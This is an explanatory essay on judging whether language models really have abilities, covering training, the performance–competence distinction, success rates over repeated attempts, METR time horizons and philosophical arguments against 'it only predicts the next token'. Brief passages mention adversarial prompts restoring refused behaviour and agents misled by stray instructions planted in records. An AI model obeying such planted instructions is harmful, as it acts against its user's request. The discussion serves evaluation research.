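# How to judge whether a language model really has an ability

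## What does it mean to say that a language model can do something?

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. These models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and people use them to write software, draft stories and attempt mathematical proofs. Researchers in computer science, cognitive science and philosophy dispute whether the models really have the abilities these uses suggest. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the dispute as starkly polarised, with one researcher finding genuine intelligence in the same system that another considers a pattern-matcher whose fluency tempts people to treat it as a person. The two have often seen the same test results but disagree about what those results prove and, more fundamentally, about what saying that a model "can" do something implies.

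Almost four centuries ago, Descartes was sure that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever someone said in its presence. Machines now do something that looks much like this, and people argue instead about what produces the answers.

### How a language model is trained and run

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary.

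In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. The network computes a probability for every token that might come next, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high probability. If the model gives too low a probability to the token that actually came next, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The algorithm repeats this across the training text, which often runs to trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. Most current models are transformers, networks in which each token starts as a generic list of numbers and each layer updates that list with information from the surrounding tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", these updates make the numbers for "it" reflect "class" rather than "student".

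Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it on sample conversations, then on responses that people have ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checked answers. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version. The model produces several attempts at a mathematics problem, perhaps eight, and a program compares each answer with the known solution. Training then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. This method does not use worked solutions, and if every attempt fails, the problem contributes nothing to that step of training. After post-training, the model is no longer optimised only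 to predict text. This is one reason to be wary of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else.

The network outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and a separate step called sampling turns these into text. A program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. Because of the randomness, the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, even though the model hasn't changed.

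Many recent models write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This lets them solve problems that no single run through the network could, because one run allows only a limited number of steps in sequence, and the written text carries partial results forward to the next run. Millière and Buckner advise against relying on this text as a transcript of how the model reached its answer, since researchers have found that its logical validity can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right. Some models even did better after training on reasoning text that was invalid or nonsensical.

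### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether a model can "really" do mathematics may be asking whether it gets the problems right, whether it does so by reasoning or understanding rather than by some shortcut, or whether it is conscious. These questions can have different answers. A pocket calculator can multiply by any ordinary standard, but hardly anyone believes that it understands multiplication or is conscious.

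Whether a language model can reason depends heavily on how reasoning is defined, and philosophers define it very differently. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker draws an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. If reasoning requires that, and models have no beliefs, then models do not reason, however many problems they solve. Other philosophers think this demands too much, because it would also exclude most animals and much of people's unconscious thinking. Nicholas Shea distinguishes calculations tied to particular content, such as producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", from procedures that work the same way for any content, such as inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". On an account like Shea's, an experiment could provide evidence about whether a model reasons, while Boghossian's account first requires an argument about belief.

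Whether a language model can do something is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some of the reasons concern the lack of a living body, and others the lack of certain feedback loops that leading theories of consciousness require. None of these reasons helps predict whether a model will solve an integral correctly, so the rest of this report leaves consciousness aside and covers what models can do and how they do it.

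### Succeeding if it "tried"

If someone asks a model for a phishing email to find out whether it can write one, they learn very little from a refusal. The model may be unable to write one, or its post-training may have made it decline a task it would do well.

Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky's work on language, distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, which is its underlying capacity. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the difference in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with an imaginary man named Kevin, whose job is to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin makes mistakes in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability. But if he sorts every vase correctly because he has seen these particular vases before with their labels on, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect a forgery. Similarly,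 a model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions, or do badly because an auxiliary factor, such as an awkward answer format, hides what it can do.

An account of ability has to say which performances count. The oldest candidate is the conditional analysis, on which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls it the most prominent of the theories that tie ability to the will. Harding and Sharadin adapt it to say, roughly, that a model has an ability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They take no position on whether models are agents, although many philosophers reserve the word "ability" for agents. In ordinary speech, people also attribute abilities to things that aren't agents, as when they say that warm air is able to hold more moisture than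 cold air.

"Tried" is in quotation marks because a language model need not have a will or make an effort. Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at a task when the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task, and they offer a behavioural test for this. Suppose a model answers 57 to 23 + 34. If it was adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt had opened with an order to reply 57 to everything, the answer would still be correct, but it would no longer vary with the numbers. Repeating the requested number would explain it better than adding, so it would not be an attempt at addition, and its correctness would not be evidence that the model can add. A model that always gives a sum one too high is still trying to add, in this minimal sense, even though it fails.

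An evaluator following this account would pose many questions under several different prompts and settings, discard the answers that were not attempts, and check how often the rest succeed. The model has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. Searching over conditions makes it easier for a model to qualify, but discarding non-attempts limits this effect, because a prompt that simply contains the answer will produce no genuine attempts. An obvious way to abuse the rule is to discard nearly everything, and Harding and Sharadin accept that a claim based on the few answers left deserves suspicion.

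On this account, a model that refuses to write the phishing email has not failed at the task, because it never attempted it. Training on human ratings would then mostly change how often a model attempts harmful tasks, not how well it does them when it tries. The evidence for this is fairly good, since an adversarial prompt or a little further training often brings the unwanted behaviour back.

In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a case that is a problem for the account. He imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sugar balls, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with this person's hand, so they would take one if they chose to. But they cannot bring themselves to choose to, so they are unable to take one even though the conditional is true.

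A model could be in the same position. Post-training might be so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin raise this case themselves and borrow a solution, which is to ask whether some action is practically available to the agent such that, by trying it, the agent would bring about the result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this solution is incomplete for humans, because "practically available" looks like another name for ability, and nobody has explained what it means. Language models seem to allow a better definition. A model assigns a probability to every possible text, so we can define an action's availability as the total probability of the texts that would count as doing it. But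 probability comes in degrees, and under the usual kind of sampling every text has a probability above zero, so the definition still needs a threshold for how probable an action must be to count as available.

### How reliable is "can"?

A good golfer who misses an easy putt can still putt, and a program that picks tokens entirely at random cannot prove theorems, even if it happens to print a correct proof. Because a single success or failure doesn't settle whether an agent has an ability, later philosophers such as Romy Jaster have defined having an ability as succeeding in a sufficiently high share of the relevant situations in which the agent intends to succeed. The definition leaves open what share is high enough, and for models the choice of threshold makes a large difference.

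Most people would say that a model can't solve a certain kind of problem if it succeeds on only 5% of attempts. But if the same model makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, a model that succeeds on a single attempt with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of at least one success in k independent attempts.

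Whether to use a model's success rate on a single attempt or its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts depends on whether the failures can be identified. If a program can check each answer, as it can with a formal proof or with code that has to pass a set of tests, one success in 50 attempts solves the problem, using 50 times the compute. If nobody can tell which answer is right, the user is left with 50 answers, most of them wrong. For dangerous tasks, the chance of at least one success is often the relevant figure, since an intruder needs to get in only once. When a job has many steps and any error is fatal, even a high success rate per step can leave a low chance of finishing. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 50-step job of this kind about 8% of the time.

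Kim and colleagues call the average success rate on a single attempt "accuracy", and the average chance of at least one success in k attempts "capability". The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one question on an invented two-question test 50% of the time and the other 5% of the time. Its accuracy is 27.5%, and its capability with 50 attempts at each question is about 96%. If further training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, accuracy rises to 45% and capability falls to 50%. That is an improvement for someone who wants one usable answer, but not for someone who has a reliable checker and plenty of computing time.

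Something like this happened when Kim and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on checked answers to two small models and sampled 256 responses to each of 500 test problems. They report results for the smaller model, which has about 1.5 billion weights. Of the problems it had originally solved between 65 and 128 times, 83% moved into the next band up. Of those it had solved between one and four times, 61% stayed in the same band and 17% dropped to zero. As described earlier, a problem with no successful attempt has no influence on the training step, so the easier problems determine how the weights change. But the training may have done more than make old abilities more dependable. When the researchers trained the original model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they trained it on correct answers from the reinforced model, it reached 74.2%,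 so those answers evidently had some quality that the original's lacked. Both models are much smaller than leading systems, and the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

A claim that a model cannot do something also needs a number. If a model fails a problem in all 256 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts.

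The best-known measure that builds reliability into its definition comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of ten hours therefore does not mean that the model works for ten hours. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. To find them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explain, METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, runs each model around eight times per task, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones. With h for the 50% horizon, t for the human time and β for the steepness, one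 can write it as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 2^(−1.39/β). For a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about two hours. A flatter curve means a wider gap between what the model does half the time and what it does dependably.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a 50% horizon of about sixteen hours, near the top of what METR's tasks could measure, and some commentators declared the chart broken. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointing out that 50% is an arbitrary and rather low bar, and that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape but much shorter horizons. In his view, the tasks had run out only for people satisfied with a 50% success rate. He is right that a 50% horizon tells an employer little about whether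 to leave a job unsupervised. That doesn't mean METR should publish a 99% horizon instead. At that level, a handful of faulty tasks would badly distort the result, and the estimate would depend on a thin tail of the curve, where a few more successes or failures would change it substantially.

Even the 50% figures are less certain than they look on a chart. METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks had 31 of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those, and the other times were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times and found that an error as large as the ordinary variation between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the rate at which they double by less than 10%, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's figure. *On the estimation and validity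 of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The method is even harder to apply to the newest systems. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure".

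### The model or the whole system?

Marcus also suspects that much of the recent improvement comes from tools such as code interpreters and from the software around the model, rather than from the model itself. If he is right, it is unclear whether the sixteen-hour horizon describes the model or the model combined with its tools and software.

The network cannot answer a question by itself. It turns a list of tokens into a list of scores, and other software has to split the text into tokens, convert the scores into probabilities and sample from them. A commercial product adds hidden instructions, filters, and often a search engine or a way to run code. Harding and Sharadin count only the network and its weights as the model, and treat everything else as conditions of the test. They admit that this choice is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed across all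 the tests may count as part of the model, and that a network combined with sufficiently elaborate software can sensibly be called a new model.

When a language model sends a long multiplication to a calculator, the system as a whole can multiply. The model itself contributes a different ability, which is to recognise that the problem calls for multiplication and write the request correctly. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between people's general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability. A filter that blocks every harmful output is roughly like the missing racquet. The filtered product cannot produce harmful text, but the model inside it still can, and anyone who obtains the weights can run it without the filter.

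Marcus's suspicion is about how much of the performance comes from the tools rather than the model. Even if it is correct, it does not show that the tasks went undone or that the horizon is an illusion. Testing it would mean swapping the model while holding the tools fixed, then removing the tools while holding the model fixed. A firm deciding whether to hand over a job should care about the complete system, but a researcher asking what training put into the weights has to test the model without the tools. It is a mistake to measure the complete system and report the result as a fact about the weights, or to test a bare model and announce that "AI" cannot do the task.

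Whether a model succeeds also depends on circumstances beyond the software around it. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models everyday computer chores, such as changing a password in a payment app, first in tidy conditions and then with ordinary trouble added: a message from an acquaintance asking for something different, stray instructions in a record, or an error that left it unclear whether an action had gone through. The chores and the correct results stayed the same, but the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. For 12 of the 13 models that had four attempts, the best of four with the trouble added was still worse than a single attempt without it. A defender of the models could reply that an assistant that obeys the acquaintance can still change a password. On the conditional analysis that is correct, because the assistant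 was no longer attempting what its user had asked, but the user still ends up with the wrong password.

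## Does "it only predicts the next word" show that the ability is missing?

Measuring an ability means choosing tasks, running the model and counting its successes. Many people think they can skip this because they already know how a language model works. They argue that it only predicts the next word (strictly, the next token), so it can't really be reasoning or doing mathematics, whatever it appears to be doing. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) collects examples of this argument. Gary Marcus called language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". The writer Cal Newport described the endless multiplications inside ChatGPT and concluded that the program imitates rather than creates.

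In this short form, the argument jumps from a true description to a denial. A version that fills the gap might go like this:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, and the model produces all its text by predicting one token after another.
2. This fully explains why the model outputs the text it does.
3. Predicting the next token does not require reasoning.
4. If something that does not require reasoning fully explains an output, the output is no evidence of reasoning.
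5. So nothing a language model outputs is evidence that it reasons.

The same argument can be made about translation, planning or any other ability. Its conclusion is weaker than "models cannot reason", but accepting it would still undermine most of the evidence anyone has about what a model can do, because that evidence comes from the model's outputs.

Arguments of this kind can be good. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) mentions a student who found the answers to a test on the internet. Once we know she had the answers, we stop treating her marks as evidence that she understands the subject, and we don't need to set her another exam first. Premise 4 describes this response. The dispute is about premises 2 and 3, which in effect claim that predicting the next token is like having the answers to the test.

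### What the word "just" adds

Cappelen and Dever use the name "Just an X" sceptic for someone who shows that a model is an X, such as a text predictor, and concludes that it is just an X. This inference is invalid. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. These examples persuade us because we already know about Jordan's life off the court and the bill's value. People disagree about what else a language model might be, so the examples show only that the sceptic has not proved that the model is just an X.

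In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this way of talking the religion of "Justaism", because it holds that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, function approximator or stochastic parrot. When a commenter on his blog wrote that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, Aaronson replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation. The joke works against people who conclude that a system will have little effect on the world because it does not truly think, but not against those who expect the effects and still deny the thinking. Aaronson accepts this. He regards whether a system thinks and how much it will affect the world as logically separate questions, and complains that people constantly confuse them.

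In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) take up Aaronson's word and make the complaint more precise. People who say "just" often fail to state which capacity the model is supposed to lack, so nobody can check whether it lacks it. Some go further and say that a model is just a machine, and that thinking is by definition something humans do. That definition makes the denial true whatever the model can do, and it would also have prevented biologists from finding out what animals can work out. A milder view is that we should demand very strong evidence, because people readily attribute thought to simple programs, as they did with the early chatbot ELIZA. Hussain and colleagues reply that people also tend to regard their own thinking as too special for any other creature to share. Neither tendency is evidence about whether a particular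 model can do a particular task.

Cappelen and Dever also consider a sceptic who adds something like premise 2, that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. They object that nobody has shown this. They also argue that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has admitted that models do these things, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has simply assumed that they don't. But the sceptic can avoid this dilemma by describing the facts neutrally, as certain words appearing on a screen after certain other words, and claiming that prediction explains those facts. This description leaves open whether models understand and answer questions. To resist this sceptic, one has to examine what prediction actually explains.

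### What training asks for and what it produces

Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the redescription fallacy as arguing that a system cannot have a cognitive capacity because we can describe its operations in simpler, less flattering terms. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of neurons firing. They allow that such an argument would be valid if it came with evidence that nothing fitting the description could ever have the capacity. Computer scientists have proved some limits of this kind for transformers, but saying that a model predicts tokens does not prove that it lacks an ability.

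In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner focus on the version about prediction and find two mistakes in it. One is to ignore post-training. On its own, this is a limited reply, because most of the data and computing power still go into pretraining, as Hussain and colleagues concede, and a sceptic can say that everything afterwards is a thin layer on top of a prediction machine. But reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards the model for being right, which changes what "predict" can mean. After enough of this training, the model still assigns a probability to each possible next token, but those probabilities are no longer estimates of how an existing text continues.

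The other mistake is to treat the goal of training as a complete description of what the trained system does, which would be a mistake even without post-training. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Deflating Deflationism* that "predicting the next token" covers a huge number of different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" involves doing arithmetic, and predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" involves completing a logical argument. Premise 3, that prediction does not require reasoning, is true for many tokens. For others, whether it is true depends on how well the model has to predict.

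Predicting the next word can require a real ability, such as addition. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, so there are about 8 quadrillion ways to add one to another. Even if a training text of ten trillion tokens consisted entirely of such sums, each taking up a single token, it would cover only about one in 800 of them. A model that reliably completes eight-digit sums therefore can't be recalling them. It has to use some procedure that gives the right result for numbers it has never seen together, and any such procedure is a way of adding.

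Before neural networks became standard, researchers predicted the next word with n-gram models, which count how often short sequences of words occur in a collection of text. An n-gram model can't do an eight-digit sum, because it has never counted that sequence. Modern language models also predict the next word, so we can't use that description to determine whether a model can add.

This shows what a sufficiently good predictor would need, but not that any particular model has learned to add. A real model may be a mediocre predictor of sums that relies on rough tricks. Likewise, Grzankowski and colleagues say that a model may fail to learn logic from the examples in its training text, but that next-token prediction doesn't imply that it must.

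### The comparison with evolution

People who resist the "only predicts" argument often compare training with evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it produced creatures that can do algebra. Hussain and colleagues jokingly describe humans as "just next-child producers". Scott Alexander develops the comparison in a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He says people are in one sense just survival-and-reproduction machines, because evolution built every faculty they have for those ends. But someone working on a maths problem is thinking about multiplying and carrying the one, not about sex or even the job that good grades might lead to. A monk can also decide to be celibate, even though evolution built his brain for reproduction.

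Humans are a counterexample to the assumption that a process with a simple goal can only produce a system that does something simple, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general principle. This argument holds however much brains differ from transformers.

The comparison with evolution is much weaker as evidence that models think. Evolution produced both people, who can do algebra, and moss, which doesn't think at all, so knowing that it favors leaving descendants tells us very little about what any one organism can do. We know that people can do algebra because we have seen them do it, and the corresponding evidence for models has to come from tests.

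Alexander admits that the analogy is slightly off because it matches up the wrong levels. Evolution produced brains that could learn algebra, but it did not teach anyone algebra. In his more careful version, the counterpart of evolution is the AI company, which designs models to make a profit. The counterpart of next-token prediction is predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting when it is wrong. On this account, a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". The methods that a learner develops this way need not look like prediction. For example, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude rotates curved shapes in a six-dimensional space to predict line breaks. The revised comparison is closer than the one with evolution, but it is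 less secure because everyone in the debate agrees that humans evolved, whereas predictive coding is a theory about how the brain works. Alexander also calls his story about the child an oversimplification.

Evolution and pretraining also reward different things. Hussain and colleagues grant that the environment in which humans evolved may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have favoured thinking in a way that prediction does not. An animal that misjudges where a tiger will jump can be killed even if every other animal would have made the same mistake. During pretraining, however, when the text contains a common misconception, a model does better by repeating it than by correcting it. Pretraining therefore rewards accuracy about the world only to the extent that the text is accurate. Hussain and colleagues respond that people wrote the text for reasons,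 so a model would predict it better by representing those reasons. This is a plausible reason to expect prediction to produce some abilities beyond imitation, but we can't infer from it which ones or how good they will be.

### When does one explanation replace another?

Grzankowski and colleagues offer the most systematic treatment of these arguments. They sort the arguments by starting point, which is either how developers trained the model or how the model computes its outputs, and by conclusion. One conclusion is that the ability is superfluous, meaning that we can explain the behaviour without it. The other is that the ability is excluded, because the model lacks something the ability requires. The table shows the four combinations, with examples that follow theirs. Several of the examples concern mental states, not abilities, but the form of the argument is the same.

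| | Superfluous | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts from training** | The training text is full of people describing their experiences. That explains why a model produces such descriptions, so we need not suppose that it has experiences. | Coherent text is evidence of understanding only if the speaker learned language by working out what other people meant. A model learned it by predicting words. |
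| **Starts from mechanism** | A model's apparent assertions are successful predictions of the next token, so we need not suppose that it has beliefs. | A model's outputs come from matrix multiplications, which involve no body, and only something with a body can feel pain. |

The four-premise argument about prediction is a superfluity argument. Grzankowski and colleagues say such an argument must meet two conditions to succeed. The debunking explanation must compete with the ordinary one, so that anyone who accepts the first has to reject the second. It must also be the better explanation, for instance because it assumes less.

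Describing the low-level operations that produced a model's answer does not by itself show that the model lacks an ability. An engineer can explain the number on a calculator's display by the voltages in its circuits, and a shopkeeper can explain it by saying that the calculator added the prices. Both are right, because a calculator adds by switching voltages. Most people also accept that a person's answer can be explained both by neurons and by what the person was thinking. Similarly, if a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 and did add the numbers, it did so by multiplying matrices. Someone who objects that the model only multiplied matrices must either agree that people don't add either, since their answers come from neurons firing, or explain how the two cases differ.

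Some philosophers do think the explanations compete in the human case. If events in the brain are enough to cause everything we do, there seems to be nothing left for our thoughts to cause. Jerry Fodor thought that if our thoughts caused nothing, practically everything he believed would be false and it would be "the end of the world". Even if the view is right, it doesn't support the claim that people add and models don't, because it applies to people too.

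Some facts about how a system works do conflict with the ordinary explanation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent-sounding conversation by looking up each reply in a huge store of prepared ones. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers broadly agree that such a machine would not be intelligent, however well it talked. A system that looked up a stored answer did not work it out, whereas one that predicted the next token may still have worked it out. So critics are right that the mechanism can matter. But language models are not literally machines of Block's kind. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

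Even if prediction and addition were competing explanations, we could not prefer prediction for the usual reason, which is that it is simpler because it does not credit the model with an ability to add. Simplicity only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and these are not. "It predicted the next token" fits the answer 57, but it would fit any other answer just as well, so no result could refute it. A model that adds should get sums right even if nobody has ever written them down, while a model that has only stored common sums should get rare ones wrong, so testing could show either of these hypotheses to be false.

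Grzankowski and colleagues argue that we should expect a model to fail on slightly changed versions of familiar problems if it relies on superficial patterns, not merely because it predicts the next word. A model that predicts the next word could rely on such patterns or have a general method, so we have to judge evidence of brittle performance separately.

They are right about the general description, but more specific facts about training and mechanism can predict a good deal. In GPT-3, for example, "940" was a single token, but "941" was split into two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think that quirks like this explain much of why language models could struggle with long sums. Someone who knew about the tokens could have guessed where some of the errors would be. "It predicts the next token" doesn't help to predict them, because it is true of every language model, whether good or bad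 at arithmetic.

### Why reports of experience are different

Grzankowski and colleagues think debunking works better when a model reports an experience, such as by writing that a question made it anxious. The training text contains a great many first-person descriptions of anxiety, pain and joy, and a model that has learned to continue such text will produce more of them. This plausibly explains the report completely, and it competes with the explanation that the model was describing a feeling.

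Reports of anxiety seem to differ from arithmetic in what a model must do to produce them. A model can't get millions of unfamiliar sums right by imitating people who add, unless its imitation includes adding. But it can describe anxiety convincingly by imitating anxious people's words, and no further test of the words would reveal whether it felt any. As Aaronson says, an AI can always claim to experience the taste of a fresh strawberry. If imitation explains such a report, the report is no longer evidence of the experience. That doesn't show that the experience is absent, just as finding a student's answer key doesn't show that the student knows nothing.

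A chatbot's statement that it can solve differential equations is poor evidence that it can, because its training text is full of people making similar claims about themselves. A hundred correct solutions to new equations are much better evidence, and the fact that the model produced them one token at a time doesn't weaken that evidence.

### Understanding, meaning, intention and belief

An exclusion argument is harder to make, because the critic must show that some condition is necessary for the ability and that models do not meet it. Grzankowski and colleagues consider the prospects for this bleak. Several critics of language models do propose such a condition and argue for it, which is why Hussain and colleagues exempt John Searle, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller from the charge of Justaism. But showing that a model lacks understanding or intentions does not necessarily show that it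 will fail at any task.

In an argument published in 1980, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man compares the shapes of the characters with those in the book, copies out the characters specified in the instructions, and passes back answers that any Chinese speaker would find sensible. He has no idea what any of it means. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols according to rules is not enough to understand them.

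Searle assumes in his story that the answers are good, so the story can't show that a computer will answer badly. Someone who accepts his conclusion can consistently expect a language model to pass every written examination in Chinese. Searle denies that the computer understands, and by understanding he means something more than answering well. The traditional reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Cappelen and Dever's reply seems weaker to me. They think that a few theorists' reactions to a strange story count for very little against billions of real exchanges in which people found that ChatGPT understood them.

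Many people felt that ELIZA understood them too. Searle distinguished between giving good answers and understanding, and users who receive good answers cannot tell whether understanding produced them.

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language, with no access to the things words refer to, cannot learn what the words mean. They imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two English speakers. The octopus is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict very accurately how one speaker will reply to the other, but it has never seen any of the things they talk about.

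Whether this follows depends on what gives words their meaning. Millière and Buckner describe a reply that draws on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a name refers to something through a chain of use leading back to the thing itself. Someone whose only beliefs about the logician Kurt Gödel are false can still talk about him, because they picked up the name from people who were already using it for him. A model trained on those people's writing might inherit the same connection. But Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name as others had, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Another reply is that words like "justice" have no object to point at and get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, which are abundant in text.

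Unlike Searle's story, the octopus story includes a claim about ability. Bender and Koller say that the octopus could not pick out the object a word refers to if someone showed it several. This claim can be tested, and it is plausible for a system that has only received text. But developers now train many models on images as well, so those models are not in the octopus's position. In 2024, Millière and Buckner were already describing systems that answer questions about pictures.

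In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together according to probabilities without meaning anything by them. In the passage that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss, Bender and her colleagues write that a model has no intention to communicate and represents neither the world nor what its reader is thinking. Their reason is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". A system could lack that intention and still have an ability, since a correct proof is correct whether or not anyone meant to communicate it. Lacking any model of the reader would be more serious, because such a system should be bad at, say, adjusting an explanation to what a beginner already knows. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system might well learn to represent what readers think and want, especially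 when developers train it on human preferences. They don't show that this happens, but the critics can't rule it out by describing the training data, since that leaves open what the network worked out from it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the most developed argument about intention. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that all language depends on intentions in this way, if only to settle which language's conventions a speaker is following. They conclude that because models have no such intentions, their outputs mean nothing, however fluent they look.

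Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack intentions partly because a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever it refers to. That is true of the initial list of numbers for a token, but a transformer then updates the list using the surrounding words, so the later layers can encode the two kinds of bat quite differently. In a further argument that does not depend on this, they imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its writings would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs, so they conclude that the outputs don't respond to meaning. But for the weights to be the same, the community would have to write the same things in the same proportions while talking about something else. It is hard to see why they would, since what people write depends on what they mean.

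Even if the argument succeeds, it gives little reason to think models can do less. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. Readers supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning" by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. If a chatbot is asked whether any mammals can fly and replies that a bat can, the reader sensibly takes "bat" to mean the animal. On this view, the reply is meaningless, but the reader has still learned something about mammals. The ability to produce text from which people reliably learn the truth is worth measuring, whether or not the text has meaning in the strict sense.

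The computer scientist Murray Shanahan raises a similar doubt about the word "believes". In passages that Cappelen and Dever quote, he writes that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless its holder can update beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. He thinks a simple question-answering system does not share our world in the way this requires. Cappelen and Dever reply that plenty of people are dogmatic and ignore evidence, yet still have beliefs. This doesn't answer Shanahan, because he requires only the ability to update, which a dogmatic person may have without using. Their other reply, an example with ChatGPT, is better. They told it that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble at random. It put the chance of red at 99.9%. When they added that the marble was small, it lowered its confidence, because the only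 small marble was blue.

This shows that a model can revise an answer when a user gives it new information, though the information came from a sentence and not from looking at a marble. Shanahan could accept the result and still refuse to call it belief. But part of his condition for belief concerns what a system can do, which varies between systems. A chatbot that only receives and produces text can't check whether it is raining outside, but if it is given access to a weather service, anyone can test whether its answer changes when the weather does.

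## When does a fact about the mechanism set a real limit?

A few specific facts about how language models work set limits on what they can do, though "it predicts the next token" is too general to show what a model lacks. Millière and Buckner warn against the redescription fallacy, but they accept that complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, can show that a transformer cannot solve some problems, even before anyone has trained it.

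### How much can a model do in a single pass?

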